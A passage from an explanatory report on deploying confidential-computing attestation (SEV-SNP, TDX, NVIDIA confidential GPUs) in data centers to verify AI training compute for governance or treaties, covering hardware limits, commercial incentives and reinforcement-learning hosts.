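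Attestation is harder to deploy on servers from outside the large manufacturers' product lines. Nertney's guide gives BIOS instructions for ASRock Rack and Supermicro boards, and Lenovo Press publishes a guide for Lenovo servers. NVIDIA states that platforms other than its example need their own validation profile. A cloud company that designs its own boards can do this work itself. A smaller operator may find that its CPU supports SEV-SNP but its board's BIOS has no setting to turn it on, and would then need an update from the board maker.

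Whether cloud providers offer the technology is mostly a business decision. Tom's Hardware lists Alibaba, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Volcano among the clouds that offer TDX, but a provider can offer confidential virtual machines without attaching GPUs to them. According to NVIDIA, Red Hat still classifies confidential GPU features in its OpenShift software as a technology preview. On a rented machine, only the provider can change the BIOS settings or the GPU's mode. This is a bigger obstacle for tenants than for governance, because an agreement could bind the provider directly.

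Software can also close part of the networking gap. NVIDIA warns that its container design doesn't protect connections between applications, which must set up their own secure channels. Training programs could do this by encrypting the gradients sent between attested guests, though this would slow training.

### What needs new hardware

No update can add a TEE to a Grace CPU, or to an Intel or AMD processor from before TDX or SEV-SNP, because the isolation depends on circuits in the chip. The same applies to GPUs older than Hopper, NVIDIA's first generation with confidential computing. For these machines, a verifier would need methods that don't rely on a TEE, such as measured boot with a physical TPM, recording network traffic or rerunning samples of the work.

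Faster networking also needs new hardware, because a network card can bypass the staging buffer only with trusted I/O. According to Tom's Hardware, Intel has not said when TDX Connect will be available.

Aging cryptography may also force replacements. Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that owners have to replace hardware when a cryptographic method built into it becomes obsolete. Intel plans to update TDX with post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The signature methods in today's chips would probably become obsolete during a treaty intended to last for decades.

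Replacing hosts should still be quicker than waiting for hardware designed for governance. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, then another four years for enough of the new chips to reach data centers. Intel and AMD hosts with TEEs are already on sale, so operators could skip the development period. But Grace is built into its rack alongside the GPUs, and operators would be unlikely to retire working Blackwell GPUs just to get a host that can attest.

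### Who would switch it on

Most of the commercial demand comes from private inference. NVIDIA's article on confidential AI factories describes a three-way trust problem in which the model owner fears the data center will steal its weights, the customer fears its data will leak, and the data center fears the software it hosts is malicious. A company that releases the decryption key only to attested machines can sell a proprietary model to a hospital or bank that insists on running it in its own building.

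Customers may also want proof of which model they are getting. Ruiloba Portilla points out that a provider could secretly switch to a cheaper model, and that businesses have no cryptographic assurance of receiving the model in their contract. This incentive is closer to governance than the desire for secrecy is, because the customer wants to know what the machine is running.

The NIST draft by Bartock and colleagues could encourage adoption but doesn't require it. It covers data used for inference in the cloud, demonstrates the method on sample health data, and describes its prototype as only one possible approach. One of its authors works for Intel. Public comment closed on July 13, 2026.

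Ruiloba Portilla's survey is meant as an early step toward minimum verifiability requirements for data centers. It also suggests trade incentives for attestation. American cloud companies could prove to foreign customers that customer data stays confidential, and importers of American chips could show that they use them as declared. A government could strengthen the importers' incentive by requiring attestation for an export license.

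Existing AI rules give operators little reason to attest their hosts. The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required companies to report large training runs. Ansari examined both, as well as the UK's voluntary approach, and found that none had created an independent technical way to verify reported training compute.

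### From private inference to training clusters

Demand for private inference could bring the hardware to training clusters even if nobody asks for attested training, because operators often buy the same servers for both. Some companies that rent training clusters may also want to turn it on to hide their weights from the cloud provider, since frontier models represent billions of dollars of investment. NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal may suit these customers.

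A developer that trains in its own data center has much less to gain from confidential mode. It owns the model, the data and the machines, so it has no outside provider to distrust. Confidential mode would protect it against some attacks by its own staff, but would slow its training and disable the tools it uses to find performance problems. Commercial adoption will therefore probably put hosts that support confidential mode into many training clusters, but developers will probably leave it off in the clusters they run themselves. A regulator or treaty would have to require its use there.

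Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores, will also add to the host computation a verifier must cover. NVIDIA sells a rack of 256 Vera CPUs for this purpose and says it can run more than 22,500 environments at once, about one for each of its 22,528 cores. These racks belong inside the governance boundary because the scores influence how the GPUs change the weights. Vera's confidential computing might let them attest, but the environments often run code the model has just written, so nobody can supply a reference hash for it in advance. The verifier could approve the software that launches and scores each task, and would also need a log of the tasks.
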